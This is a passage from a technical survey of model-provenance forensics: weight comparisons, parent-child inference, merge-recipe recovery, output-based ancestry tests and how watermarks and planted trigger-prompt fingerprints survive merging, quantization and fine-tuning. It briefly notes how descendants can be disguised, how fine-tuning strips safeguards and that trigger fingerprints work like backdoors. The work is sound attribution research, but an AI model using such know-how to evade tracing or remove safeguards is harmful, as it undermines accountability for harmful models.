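| Quantized copy | 6 | 0.999 |
| LoRA fine-tune, folded into the weights | 3 | 0.998 |
| Full fine-tune | 3 | 0.980 |
| Pruned copy, with 30 to 70% of weights removed | 9 | 0.937 |
| Distilled student | 3 | 0.002 |
| Independently trained model | 21 | 0.003 |

The distilled students started from fresh random weights, so the test correctly detected no inherited weights. Cisco's definitions count distillation as descent, so an investigator who follows them would need other evidence to detect distillation.

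Plain cosine similarity also had an AUROC of 1.0 on both sets, so these results don't show that the new signature is better. But when Thakur and Khoury disguised descendants without changing their outputs, the signature still separated the pairs perfectly, as did a slower method that first aligns the two models. The AUROC of plain cosine similarity fell to 0.80 in the worst cases, and that of two other weight comparisons fell to 0, meaning they ranked every related pair below every unrelated pair. In a separate attack on a small network, though, the researchers pushed a descendant's signature score down to the level of unrelated models with a 1.5% loss in performance. Pushing it reliably below that level caused a 12% loss.

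The researchers also compared Llama 2 with ten public models. Meta's chat version scored 0.995, another chat model, Vicuna, scored 0.996, and CodeLlama, which had gone through much more training, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models with the same architecture scored no higher than 0.0004. The gap is wide, but the formal statistical guarantee is weak. If a suspect model scores above all n unrelated models, the p-value is 1/(n + 1), so with seven models it can be no lower than 1/8. Lowering it further would require more independently trained models with the same architecture, and few exist.

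*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compares models using the singular values of their weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. These values don't depend on the order of the hidden units. For each layer, the researchers take the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which gives the overall size of the matrix. A model with 32 layers yields 32 numbers for each type of matrix. They then calculate how closely the sequences from two models rise and fall together, lengthening the shorter sequence if the lengths differ.

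The results cover more than 110 pairs of models. The researchers started with 57 distinct pairs and doubled the number by making copies with a little random noise added to the weights. Of the 57 pairs, 20 shared a base model, ten were different sizes from one series, and 27 had unrelated origins. The score perfectly separated the pairs with a shared base from the same-series pairs, but so did two older methods.

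The improvement was in telling same-series pairs from unrelated ones, where the new score had an AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.655 and 0.256 for the older methods. This comparison is more about who built a model than about its ancestry. The two groups' scores also overlapped. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, from the same series, scored 0.45, while Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, from different companies, scored 0.62. Adding noise lowered the score for two Gemma models from 0.62 to 0.03, so the score isn't always stable for models in the same series.

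For models that share a base, Chen and colleagues use a second score, which compares the directions that the matrices stretch most. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on increasingly large portions of Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers. The score fell from 0.976 with a tenth of the data to 0.889 with all of it. An investigator could use it to estimate how much a step changed the weights, but a large change isn't necessarily harmful.

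### Telling the parent from the child

All of these scores stay the same if the investigator swaps the two models. Zhu and colleagues say their tests can't distinguish a fine-tune and its parent from two fine-tunes of a common ancestor. To trace a fault along a chain, the investigator also needs to know which model came first.

In an early attempt in 2024, Horwitz and colleagues noticed that extreme weights became more common during general pretraining and less common during specialized fine-tuning. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, could therefore indicate which of two related models came first. The researchers combined kurtosis with the distances between models and used a standard algorithm to find the family tree that best fit both.

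On collections of 105 image models, the method recovered between 83% and 100% of the links, including their direction. It also reconstructed the published history of five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion with one mistake, identifying version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3 instead of a sibling. The method required users to specify whether each model came from general or specialized training, and it could assign each model only one parent.

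The approach did less well on language models. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 176 language models in 16 families, and it identified the original base model in only 18.8% of the families. Given a parent and its child, the kurtosis rule correctly identified which model was the parent 74.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Li and colleagues' own method uses a third member of the family, which they call a witness. Suppose the parent is at the center of a map, with one child a mile to the east and the witness, another child, a mile to the north. From the parent, the directions to the two children are 90 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is 0. From the eastern child, the directions to the parent and the witness are 45 degrees apart, and the cosine is 0.71. Separate fine-tunes of one model usually change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions,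 so the model with the lower cosine is probably the parent.

The general formula allows for changes of different sizes and directions. Let ρ be the cosine similarity between the child's and the witness's changes from the parent. Let λ be the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's. Then

cosine seen from the parent = ρ

cosine seen from the child = (λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

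The method picks the right parent when ρ, the similarity between the child's change and the witness's, is less than λ/2, where λ is the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's. If the two changes are equally large, the method works until ρ reaches 0.5. But if the child's change is a hundredth the size of the witness's, a similarity above 0.005 makes the method pick the wrong parent. This could be a problem when tracing harmful behavior, because a very short fine-tune can remove a model's safeguards. The method can also fail when two modifiers did similar things. A Bulgarian and a Ukrainian fine-tune of Gemma, both from the institute INSAIT, had a similarity of 0.58, and each led to a wrong answer when it served as the witness for the other.

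With one witness, the method picked the right parent 95.3% of the time. A variant that compares only the main directions of change found the base model in all 16 families. Averaging over more witnesses improved the results. When the researchers quantized every model in three families to 8 bits, the method still identified which model was the parent in all 37 parent-child pairs, using every available witness. With a single witness, it did so in 97.0% of tests. The researchers did not report results at 4 bits, the precision of E in the invented chain.

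The researchers took the correct answers from the models' Hugging Face pages, so an error on a page could make a correct inference look wrong or a wrong one look correct. Most of the models were fine-tuned directly from a base model. To test longer chains, Li and colleagues fine-tuned five models three times in a row. When given the base model, the method put the three steps in the right order every time.

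These direction results assume the investigator already knows that one model is the other's direct parent. Deciding whether two models are parent and child or siblings was harder, with an accuracy of 82.4% when both kinds of pair counted equally. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* that someone seeking undeserved credit for a model could exploit this kind of confusion by presenting its grandparent, or another close relative, as its parent. The same trick could presumably shift blame onto the wrong modifier.

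Li and colleagues merged pairs of fine-tunes from the same family, then tried to determine whether the merge or the base came first. With one witness, they were right at least 95.7% of the time. But the method doesn't identify the models that went into the merge. For the invented chain, it could probably show that D came after A, but not that D was made from B and C.

### Recovering the recipe of a merge

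Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, can often identify which models were merged and in what proportions if the investigator has a list of candidates. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, always sampling the same positions in each matrix. If a merge is a weighted sum of its parents, the samples from the merge are the same weighted sum of the parents' samples.

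The obvious way to find the proportions is to look for the combination of candidates that best matches the merge. This works badly because the candidates are nearly identical, so small errors can swing the answer a long way. Bin Adil and Aamir get around the problem by requiring the proportions to add up to 1, which lets them subtract the common base model from everything:

D − A ≈ β_B (B − A) + β_C (C − A)

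The equation now involves only what each fine-tune changed, and these changes usually point in quite different directions. The method uses least squares to find the values of β that minimize the sum of the squared errors, and assigns any remaining proportion to the base.

Suppose that D is 70% B and 30% C, and that the investigator samples three weights from each model:

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
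|---|---|---|---|
| A (base) | 0.500 | −0.300 | 0.800 |
| B | 0.510 | −0.300 | 0.790 |
| C | 0.500 | −0.280 | 0.810 |
| D (merge) | 0.507 | −0.294 | 0.796 |

Only B changed the first weight, by 0.010, and D differs from A there by 0.007, so B's share is 0.7. Only C changed the second weight, by 0.020, and D differs from A there by 0.006, so C's share is 0.3. B lowered the third weight by 0.010 and C raised it by 0.010, so with these shares D should differ from A there by 0.7 × (−0.010) + 0.3 × 0.010 = −0.004, and it does.

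Now suppose that rounding changes D's third weight from 0.796 to 0.797. No pair of shares now fits all three weights exactly. Least squares gives 0.66 for B and 0.31 for C, leaving 0.03 for the base. An error of 0.001 in one weight has moved B's share by about 0.04. Real fits use about half a million sampled weights, so such errors largely average out.

Merges made with methods such as TIES aren't exact weighted sums. Bin Adil and Aamir expected this to increase the error but not to change the estimated shares much. They tested their tool on merges whose makers had published the recipes. Monarch-7B's maker had combined three models with weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, using a method that drops some changes at random. The tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. For NeuralPipe-7B, whose maker had varied the proportions from layer to layer, the estimates for the attention matrices correlated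 at 0.999 with the published values.

The tool still labeled Monarch-7B "ambiguous" because adding more parents removed only 22% of the error left by the best single parent, below the 30% threshold for calling a model a merge. The figure for NeuralPipe-7B was 78%. Bin Adil and Aamir set the threshold at 30% because an ordinary fine-tune can reach about 25% by chance when the candidate list includes its relatives. They consider a false accusation the worst mistake a lineage tool can make.

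The results also depend heavily on the list of candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tune of Monarch-7B. When Monarch-7B was on the list, the tool assigned it a share of 1.000. When it was missing, the tool spread the shares over more distant ancestors and assigned 0.44 to one grandparent. That figure reflects similarity between related models, and nobody used it as a proportion in a merge recipe. The tool did not, however, classify AlphaMonarch-7B as a merge.

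Bin Adil and Aamir also tested whether modelDNA could find a model's parent. It ranked the true parent first for all 13 models they scored and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. However, a tool that wrongly matches nearly 3% of unrelated pairs could, by luck, make no false matches in 107 independent tests. Many of the pairs share a model, so they amount to fewer than 107 independent tests.

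An investigator who has only E, the 4-bit model in the invented chain, could still learn something about its ancestry with this tool. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. At 4-bit precision, though, the tool can't always distinguish a quantized copy from a light fine-tune, because rounding and light training change the weights by similar amounts.

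### Why a proved ancestor is not a proved cause

Suppose all of these methods work perfectly on the invented chain. The investigator learns that E is a quantized copy of D, that D is half B and half C, and that B and C are fine-tunes of A. These shares don't justify assigning half of the harmful answers to B's maker and half to C's, because they describe only how someone mixed the weights. Almost all of the harm came from the combination of the two updates.

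A high lineage score can't rule out a step as the source of the harmful behavior either. These tests recognize descendants because most of what fine-tuning changes has little effect on the score. Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995 against its base, even though Meta had turned a model that continues text into an assistant that refuses dangerous requests. Training those refusals away might also barely change the score.

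The investigator can use the lineage to identify which checkpoints to download and test, and a merge's recipe to build versions that each leave out one update.

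## Experiments that infer ancestry from outputs alone

A company can run a model on its own servers and let the public use it without releasing the weights. If E, the last model in the invented chain, were available only through such a service, an investigator couldn't compare its weights with those of other models. She could still send the same prompts to E and to public models that might be its ancestors, and compare the responses.

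### Agreement on the next word

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) sets out the basic test. The investigator writes short random prompts whose next word is hard to guess. ("To be or not to" is useless because almost any model continues it with "be".) She counts how often the suspect and a candidate ancestor produce the same next token, then repeats the comparison between the suspect and control models, which resemble the candidate in purpose but are known not to be ancestors. The candidate passes only if it agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

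Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 540. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 7,000 tests. The method also tightens its thresholds to account for the number of controls.

Nikolić and colleagues ran the test on two collections with more than 600 models in total, none larger than 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95% of the links it identified were real, and it found 80 to 90% of the real links.

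On the collection of smaller models, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of real links found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of declared links that were real from 95% to 92%. The test checks only whether the candidate is more similar to the suspect than the controls are, so with enough prompts, even a slight similarity caused by something other than ancestry becomes statistically significant.

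The choice of controls therefore matters a lot. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of declared links that were real fell to 55% on one collection and below 10% on the other, which included many specialized models. Two unrelated medical models can easily look like parent and child if all the controls are general-purpose.

### Shared mistakes

Competent models tend to give the same correct answers, so their mistakes may be better evidence of their ancestry. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a public test and keeps those that the candidate ancestor gets wrong. The candidate must choose the same wrong answer in most orderings of the options and clearly prefer it, and an unrelated model must usually choose a different answer. The 40 best questions become the fingerprint. The investigator asks the suspect model each one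 with the options in four different orders, and the score is the share of the 160 responses that repeat the candidate's mistake.

In one example, a chat version of Qwen-2.5-7B matched its base model on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched on 10. With 40 random questions, the chat version matched on 32 and Qwen3-1.7B on 21.

The benchmark has 56 public models in seven groups, each with a base model and seven relatives. Three of the groups are Qwen models with similar designs and training but separate origins, which makes them hard to tell apart. Stemma's AUROC across 770 pairs was 0.967. With the threshold set to pass 1% of unrelated pairs, it detected 87.8% of the related ones.

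A 1% false positive rate can still produce many false accusations. If 100 of 10,000 suspect models descended from the candidate, a test with that rate that detects about 88% of descendants would find about 88 of them and wrongly flag about 99 other models.

Nikolić and colleagues' test had an AUROC of only 0.556 on the same benchmark, mainly because the prompt format differed between models. The researchers gave base models plain text but gave most suspects the text inside a chat format, sometimes with added instructions. When every model received plain text, Nikolić and colleagues' test scored 0.988 and Stemma 0.965, although Stemma still found more related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. Stemma's tolerance of different formats is useful because an investigator often can't control the format a service uses. Stemma also had an AUROC of 0.995 when the researchers added role-play instructions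 or document search.

Stemma needs only text from the suspect, but it needs the candidate's numerical scores for each answer. Needing more than text from one of the models is common among tests described as black-box. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) calls some of these tests "semi-black-box" because they require full access to the source model. *SetPrint* (2026) needs only 200 text responses from each model, and compares how the two models' responses change when the investigator adds typing errors to a query.

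A match in Stemma doesn't show which model came first, because the benchmark counts any two members of a group as related. An operator who recognized the public questions could also change the model's answers to them. Zhang, Safronov and Martin advise against using a score as the sole basis for attribution.

### Returning a set of candidates

A model in a chain can have several ancestors, so the method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) returns a set of candidates instead of a single one. It measures how far each candidate's responses are from the suspect's. It then shuffles these distances among the candidates on every prompt, 1,000 times, to test whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. If so, the method adds that candidate to the set and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate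 passes.

The researchers prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the set will contain every true ancestor on the list at least 95% of the time, or at another rate the user chooses. They tested this on 455 models of up to 3 billion parameters, usually with 100,000 prompts. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average.

The 95% guarantee covers only the risk of missing an ancestor. The set can still include an unrelated model that resembles the suspect more than the other candidates do, and Qiu and colleagues note that longer candidate lists are more likely to contain such models, for instance from the same family. The method also cannot recover an ancestor that isn't on the list or that no longer resembles the suspect more than unrelated models do.

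They also suggest using the p-value from the first round as a "non-infringement score" in disputes. It averaged above 0.85 when no ancestor was on the list and close to zero when one was. The score separates the two cases well, but like any p-value, it isn't the probability that a model is non-infringing.

### What shared training data does to the scores

All of these tests assume that descendants resemble their ancestors more than unrelated models do. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) measures the difference across 32 models whose makers had documented how they were related. Each model received the same 250 prompts, and its 20 most likely next tokens were recorded for each prompt. The similarity score for two models is the number of tokens their lists share divided by the number of distinct tokens on the two lists combined. If two lists of 20 share 10 tokens, the score is 10/30, or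 0.33.

| Relationship | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 3 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tune and its base | 3 | 0.39 |
| Same family, different size | 36 | 0.38 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.37 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 |

The models in the top row share no weights, yet they scored higher than fine-tunes paired with their own bases. The top two rows have only three pairs each, and the gap narrows to 0.35 against 0.33 after correcting for tokens that the models list regardless of the prompt. The three fine-tunes had also been trained heavily on another model's outputs. An ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.81 against its base. So a very high score may still indicate descent, but a moderate one could come from shared weights or shared data.

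Shared data has an effect even when the models come from different organizations. Models that other organizations had trained on the same collection of text, including one with a quite different architecture, also scored well above unrelated models.

Shared data can mislead Nikolić and colleagues' test too. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the test to two Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI had trained separately on nearly the same text. The two models agreed on 79.8% of prompts, while one agreed with its own fine-tune on only 77.1%. The test would have classified the two models as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

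TokenPrint is more useful for narrowing a list of candidate base models than for identifying the base. Wu and colleagues tested it on five models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its own model, R1. Among 33 candidates, the true base ranked first for one model and second for the other four.

The main results come from a layer near the end of the model, and reading that layer requires the weights. The final outputs worked slightly better, though, and a service that reveals only the five most likely next tokens would be enough to recognize models from the same group with an AUROC of 0.87. A model stored at 4 bits, like E, scored 0.82 to 0.85 against the original.

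### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues found a way to rule out shared data as the explanation. Language models remember text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. Developers usually shuffle the data before training, so a model with no connection to a particular training run should not remember that run's later passages better than its earlier ones, even if it trained on the same text.

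The claimant takes a sample of her training passages and finds the probability that the suspect model assigns to each. She divides each probability by the one from an unrelated reference model, because some passages are easier to predict than others. She calculates the correlation between these ratios and the passages' positions in her training order. If the suspect is independent of her training run, the correlation's p-value is exact, whatever data the suspect's maker used.

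The correlation is typically only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many passages. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. They estimated that a test through a commercial service would cost about $180 at May 2025 prices. If the service returns only text, the claimant can estimate the probabilities by sampling. One sample for each of 3 million passages gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo-7B.

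This test requires the claimant to have shuffled the training passages and kept them, along with a record of their order. Many developers don't want to reveal their data, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. An outside judge would also need evidence that the record is genuine, because a dishonest claimant could invent an order to fit the suspect's probabilities.

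A separate version of the test works on text that the suspect model has already produced, such as social media posts. The claimant repeats the last part of training from a saved checkpoint, with the data in different orders, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. With very small models, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. But the test lost its power once the suspect model's maker had fine-tuned it on about 1% as many documents as the original training used.

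An exact p-value can show that the suspect depends on the claimant's training order, but this doesn't quite prove that the suspect's weights came from the claimant's. Several Pythia models of different sizes were trained on the same data in the same order without sharing any weights. Distillation might also carry a trace of the order from teacher to student, since the student's training text depends on what the teacher has memorized. Pythia-2.8b-deduped is documented as trained on data without duplicates, but the test matched it to the order of the data with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, so the documentation is probably wrong.

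### The parent and the teacher

DeepSeek's distilled models have one ancestor by weights and another by training text. For the version with 7 billion parameters, TokenPrint correctly ranked Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the source of its weights, first. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) correctly identified R1 as the source of the same model's training text.

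The test replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five tags, so it compares grammatical patterns and ignores content. It then identifies which possible teacher's patterns are unusually close to the suspect model's. It correctly identified R1 as the teacher of two distilled models and of twelve models that others had made from them, ten of which had no further training on R1 text. It did not attribute the two original Qwen models to R1, so the patterns must have come from the distillation.

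*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) found the same pattern in two students trained on GPT outputs. One started from a Qwen model and the other from a Llama model, but the researchers' classifier attributed both to GPT. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that even a deliberately planted fingerprint can pass from teacher to student this way.

An investigator who has an earlier checkpoint of the student can separate the teacher's influence from what was already there. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more probable a teacher's responses became between the earlier checkpoint and the later one. This comparison identified the right teacher for all 19 students in controlled experiments. Using only the later checkpoint's probabilities often did worse than guessing. The method needs the probability that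 each model assigns to a given text, which many services don't provide.

The earlier checkpoint also has to predate the distillation. Jang and colleagues found that, on mathematics prompts, the method identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve descendants when they compared them with the original Qwen models, but of only three when they compared them with models that had already learned from R1. The method detects what changed between two checkpoints, so it can't detect a teacher whose influence is present in both.

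### Where output tests and weight tests disagree

Tests on weights and tests on outputs usually agree for an ordinary fine-tune or a quantized copy, but they can differ in the other cases below.

| Suspect's relation to the candidate | Weight tests | Output tests |
|---|---|---|
| Copy with its hidden units reordered | Simple comparisons can miss it | Detect it, because the outputs are the same |
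| Descendant with a great deal of further training | Can still detect it | May miss it |
| Separate model trained on the same data | Find no link | May report a link |
| Student distilled from the candidate | Find no link if it started from new weights | May report a link |

CodeLlama is an example of the second row, since its weights were a more reliable sign of its descent from Llama 2 than its predictions were. In the last row, a reported link is correct under Cisco's rules, but someone claiming that a company copied her weights would need to rule out distillation.

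Access to a model's internal activity doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven unrelated models and found similarities between 0.61 and 0.80. One established method treats models as unrelated only if they score below 0.5. Replacing the trained weights with random ones made most of the similarities much lower, so training itself seems to make models more alike.

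In the invented chain, output tests might well link E to A, B, C and D, but the investigator couldn't rely on them to put the four in order or to rule out a separate model trained on the same data. She could use the results to decide which developers to ask for records and to support a request for E's weights.

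## Experiments on whether watermarks and planted fingerprints survive modification

The tests described so far rely on traces that ordinary training leaves in a model. A developer can also plant a signal in her model before releasing it, to recognize its descendants later. If B's maker in the invented chain had done this, an investigator might detect the signal in E's answers without having any weights. This would work only if the signal survived the merge that produced D and the quantization that produced E.

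### Three kinds of planted signal

A text watermark gives a model a slight preference for certain words. In a widely used version, a secret key and the preceding token determine which tokens are on a "green" list, so the list changes as the text goes on. Software raises the scores of the green tokens while the model writes. Adding 2 to a green token's score makes it about 7.4 times as likely relative to tokens not on the list. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch this software off, so the developer has to train the preference into the weights. She uses the original model with the software on as a teacher, and trains a copy to produce the same next-token probabilities without the software.

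The test counts green tokens. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, give the statistic as

z = (G − γL) / √(γ(1 − γ)L)

G is the number of green tokens in the text, L is the length of the text in tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If γ is 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. A text of that length with 80 green tokens has a z of 4.9, which would hardly ever happen by chance. A z threshold of 1.64 wrongly flags about 5% of unmarked texts, and a 200-token text passes it with 61 green tokens.

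A weight watermark is a pattern of small random changes to a model's weights. In one such method, GaussMark, the owner adds secret random numbers to a weight matrix. To test whether a text came from the marked model, the owner calculates which changes to that matrix would make the text more probable, then checks whether those changes correlate with the secret numbers. Text from the marked model tends to pass because the secret numbers influenced its wording.

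A planted fingerprint is often a secret prompt with a fixed reply. The developer fine-tunes her model to answer a string of gibberish with, say, the word "transformer". Later she sends the string to a suspect model and checks whether it gives the same answer. This works like the backdoors discussed earlier, except that the reply is harmless.

### Which watermarks survive which changes

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, planted five watermarks in separate copies of Llama-2-7B. Two were text watermarks: the green-list watermark and KTH, which uses a repeating secret sequence of random numbers to choose among likely tokens. Two were weight watermarks: GaussMark and Unremovable, which permanently adds a random number to each token's score. The fifth was a "targeted" green-list watermark, which they trained only into weights that later fine-tuning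 seemed less likely to disturb.

They quantized, pruned, merged or fine-tuned each marked model, then had it continue 100 news articles by 200 tokens each. The table shows the percentage of texts in which the test detected the watermark, at a 5% false positive rate, so a figure near 5% means the watermark is effectively gone.

| Change | Green-list | KTH | Unremovable | GaussMark | Targeted green-list |
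|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 81 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| 4-bit quantization (NF4) | 98 | 77 | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| Pruning half the weights (Wanda) | 100 | 79 | not tested | 97 | 99 |
| Merge with 30% unmarked base | 82 | 18 | 98 | 82 | 83 |
| Merge with 50% unmarked base | 50 | 15 | 93 | 68 | 59 |
| Merge with 70% unmarked base | 17 | 11 | 83 | 33 | 34 |
| LoRA on math, 2,500 steps | 99 | 47 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
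| Full fine-tune on math, 2,500 steps | 55 | 12 | 51 | 66 | 69 |
| Full fine-tune on web text, 500 steps | 35 | 9 | 24 | 48 | 34 |
| Full fine-tune on web text, 2,500 steps | 22 | 10 | 23 | 29 | 22 |

With 100 texts per test, a figure near 50% could be off by about 10 points, but the pattern is clear. Quantization and pruning did little damage to the watermarks, probably because both are designed to preserve the model's behavior, which includes the watermark. Merging diluted most of the watermarks, and full fine-tuning on web text wore all of them down within 500 steps.

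Unremovable's good results under merging are partly due to the merging formula used in the test, SLERP. Because the base model has none of the watermark's random numbers, an equal merge with SLERP keeps them at 71% of their original size instead of 50%. The watermark also needs an extra layer that standard models don't have, and anyone can disable that layer.

Casper and colleagues cite this study when they list quantization among the changes that can make watermarks undetectable, but the study found that quantization caused almost no loss. Other watermarks can be more sensitive to quantization. *MarkTune* (2025) reports that 8-bit quantization reduced detection of its watermark from 96% to 75%, at a 1% false positive rate.

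How well a watermark survives also depends on the subject of the test prompts. Gloaguen and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on math, the watermarks held up much worse in answers to math problems than in news articles. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, found a similar gap after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on instructions and answers. At a 1% false positive rate, the test still detected the green-list watermark in 95% of news texts, but in only 9% of answers to instructions. For their own watermark, the rates were 100% and 70%. An investigator should therefore try prompts on subjects far from the later modifiers' training data.

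Training a watermark into a model more thoroughly can help it survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues trained the green-list watermark into a small GPT-2 model with about 9 billion tokens of text instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on math, the detection rate was 81% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 48% for the shorter training. Most of the benefit came early, and training for longer eventually stopped helping. Newer designs also fade more slowly, but they don't last. The watermark in *OpenMarkX* (2025) was detectable in 37% of texts after 1,500 steps of math fine-tuning, at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 23% for the best older method.

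All of these rates are for single texts, but Hwang and colleagues point out that someone testing a model can combine many responses. Suppose fine-tuning has weakened a watermark until 28% of tokens are green instead of the 25% expected by chance. With 200 tokens, z would be about 1, which could easily happen by chance, but with 10,000 tokens it would be about 6.9. A watermark that looks lost in the table might therefore still be detectable with enough queries. The tester has to remove repeated passages before computing z, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

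A stronger watermark is easier to detect but degrades the text more. Hwang and colleagues re-examined an earlier fingerprint that watermarks a model's French but not its other output. Accuracy on French benchmark questions fell only from 64% to 61%, but perplexity in open-ended French writing rose from 4.6 to 28.3. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. To limit the damage, they favor a green token only when the model already scores it nearly as high as the top-scoring token.

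### Training a watermark to survive merging

Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, include merging in the training itself. They start with an unmarked model, θ₀, and train a copy of it, θ. At every step they pick a random share α between 0.1 and 1 and form a temporary merge:

θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

They then adjust θ to reduce this loss, summed over the tokens of a training text:

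loss = Σ KL(teacher's next-token probabilities ‖ θ_M's next-token probabilities)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The teacher is the original model with the green-list software switched on. Standard training makes θ match the teacher, but this method requires the merged model to match it, even when θ contributes only a tenth of the weights.

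The researchers tested this on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the marked model separately on math and on German. Fine-tuning alone cut detection from at least 95% to between 14% and 41%, with either kind of watermark training. They then merged the two fine-tuned models in equal parts, using three merging methods. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, with standard training first and the new training second.

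| Merging method | English text | German text | Math answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 33% → 47% | 26% → 73% | 5% → 42% |
| SLERP | 35% → 47% | 22% → 70% | 8% → 53% |
| TIES | 30% → 49% | 54% → 78% | 11% → 33% |

With the new training, the watermark was easier to detect in each merge than in either fine-tune alone. Averaging probably helps because it halves each fine-tune's changes but keeps all of the watermarked base model they share. The standard watermark had the same shared base, but it recovered only in the TIES merges on German text.

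The new watermark also outperformed the standard one after repeated merging. When the researchers merged the math and German model again with a French fine-tune, it did better in all three kinds of text. In a separate test, they merged the watermarked base with a fine-tune, then merged the result with a fine-tune again. When they used TIES in equal parts, the new watermark raised detection from 32% to 42% in English, from 10% to 40% in German and from 6% to 35% in math. A test on a single text would still miss the new watermark more than half the time.

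The method also improved detection of other watermarks. In equal merges with the unmarked base model, detection of the KTH watermark rose from about 2% to 87%. On a smaller Qwen model, detection of the green-list watermark rose only from 27% to 45%.

Quality before merging was about the same as with standard watermark training. English perplexity was 5.7, compared with 5.4 for standard training and 3.8 for the unmarked model, and most benchmark scores differed by a point or two. One exception was the French fine-tune, which scored 54% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 61% for its standard counterpart. The new training took about 48 GPU-hours instead of 16.

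### How secret prompts fare

Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024), in *MergePrint*, had already used temporary merges to protect a secret prompt. They first search for a gibberish prompt that makes the developer's model somewhat likely to give the chosen reply. Then they fine-tune the model so that the reply appears even when merging shrinks the model's changes from the base by 90%. The fine-tuning takes only 18 steps because the prompt already makes the reply more likely.

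Researchers planted the reply "transformer" in WizardMath, a math model based on Llama 2, and merged it with other models. The reply survived when WizardMath made up only 10% of the merge, while two earlier kinds of fingerprint had nearly disappeared at 50%. It also survived in equal merges of up to seven models, except that adding the seventh removed it from a TIES merge. Fine-tuning on 52,000 instructions, 8-bit quantization and pruning half the weights left it intact, but pruning 60% destroyed it. None of seven other models gave the reply, which is reassuring, but seven models are too few to establish a very low false positive rate.

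Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, instead rely on planting many fingerprints. They planted 24,576 prompt-and-reply pairs in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without much loss in quality. The prompts are ordinary English, so a service can't easily filter them out. For each prompt, the researchers excluded the most likely next tokens, which together have about 80% of the probability, and randomly chose the reply from the k next most likely tokens. This makes the reply unusual but sensible. A model with 8,192 planted pairs still gave more than 60% of the planted replies after fine-tuning on instructions.

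Having many pairs matters because an unrelated model may match some of them by luck. If M is the number of pairs and the owner requires at least m matches, the false positive rate is at most

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

With k = 3, six matches out of ten give a bound of 24%, which is useless as evidence. The same proportion of 1,024 pairs gives a bound below 10⁻⁶⁰. The bound assumes that an unrelated model might match up to a third of the replies, so it provides no evidence when fewer than that survive. In an equal merge with Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model, 61% of 1,024 replies survived, well above that threshold. When the marked model made up only 20% of the merge, 11% survived, so the owner would need another argument that so many matches could not be chance.

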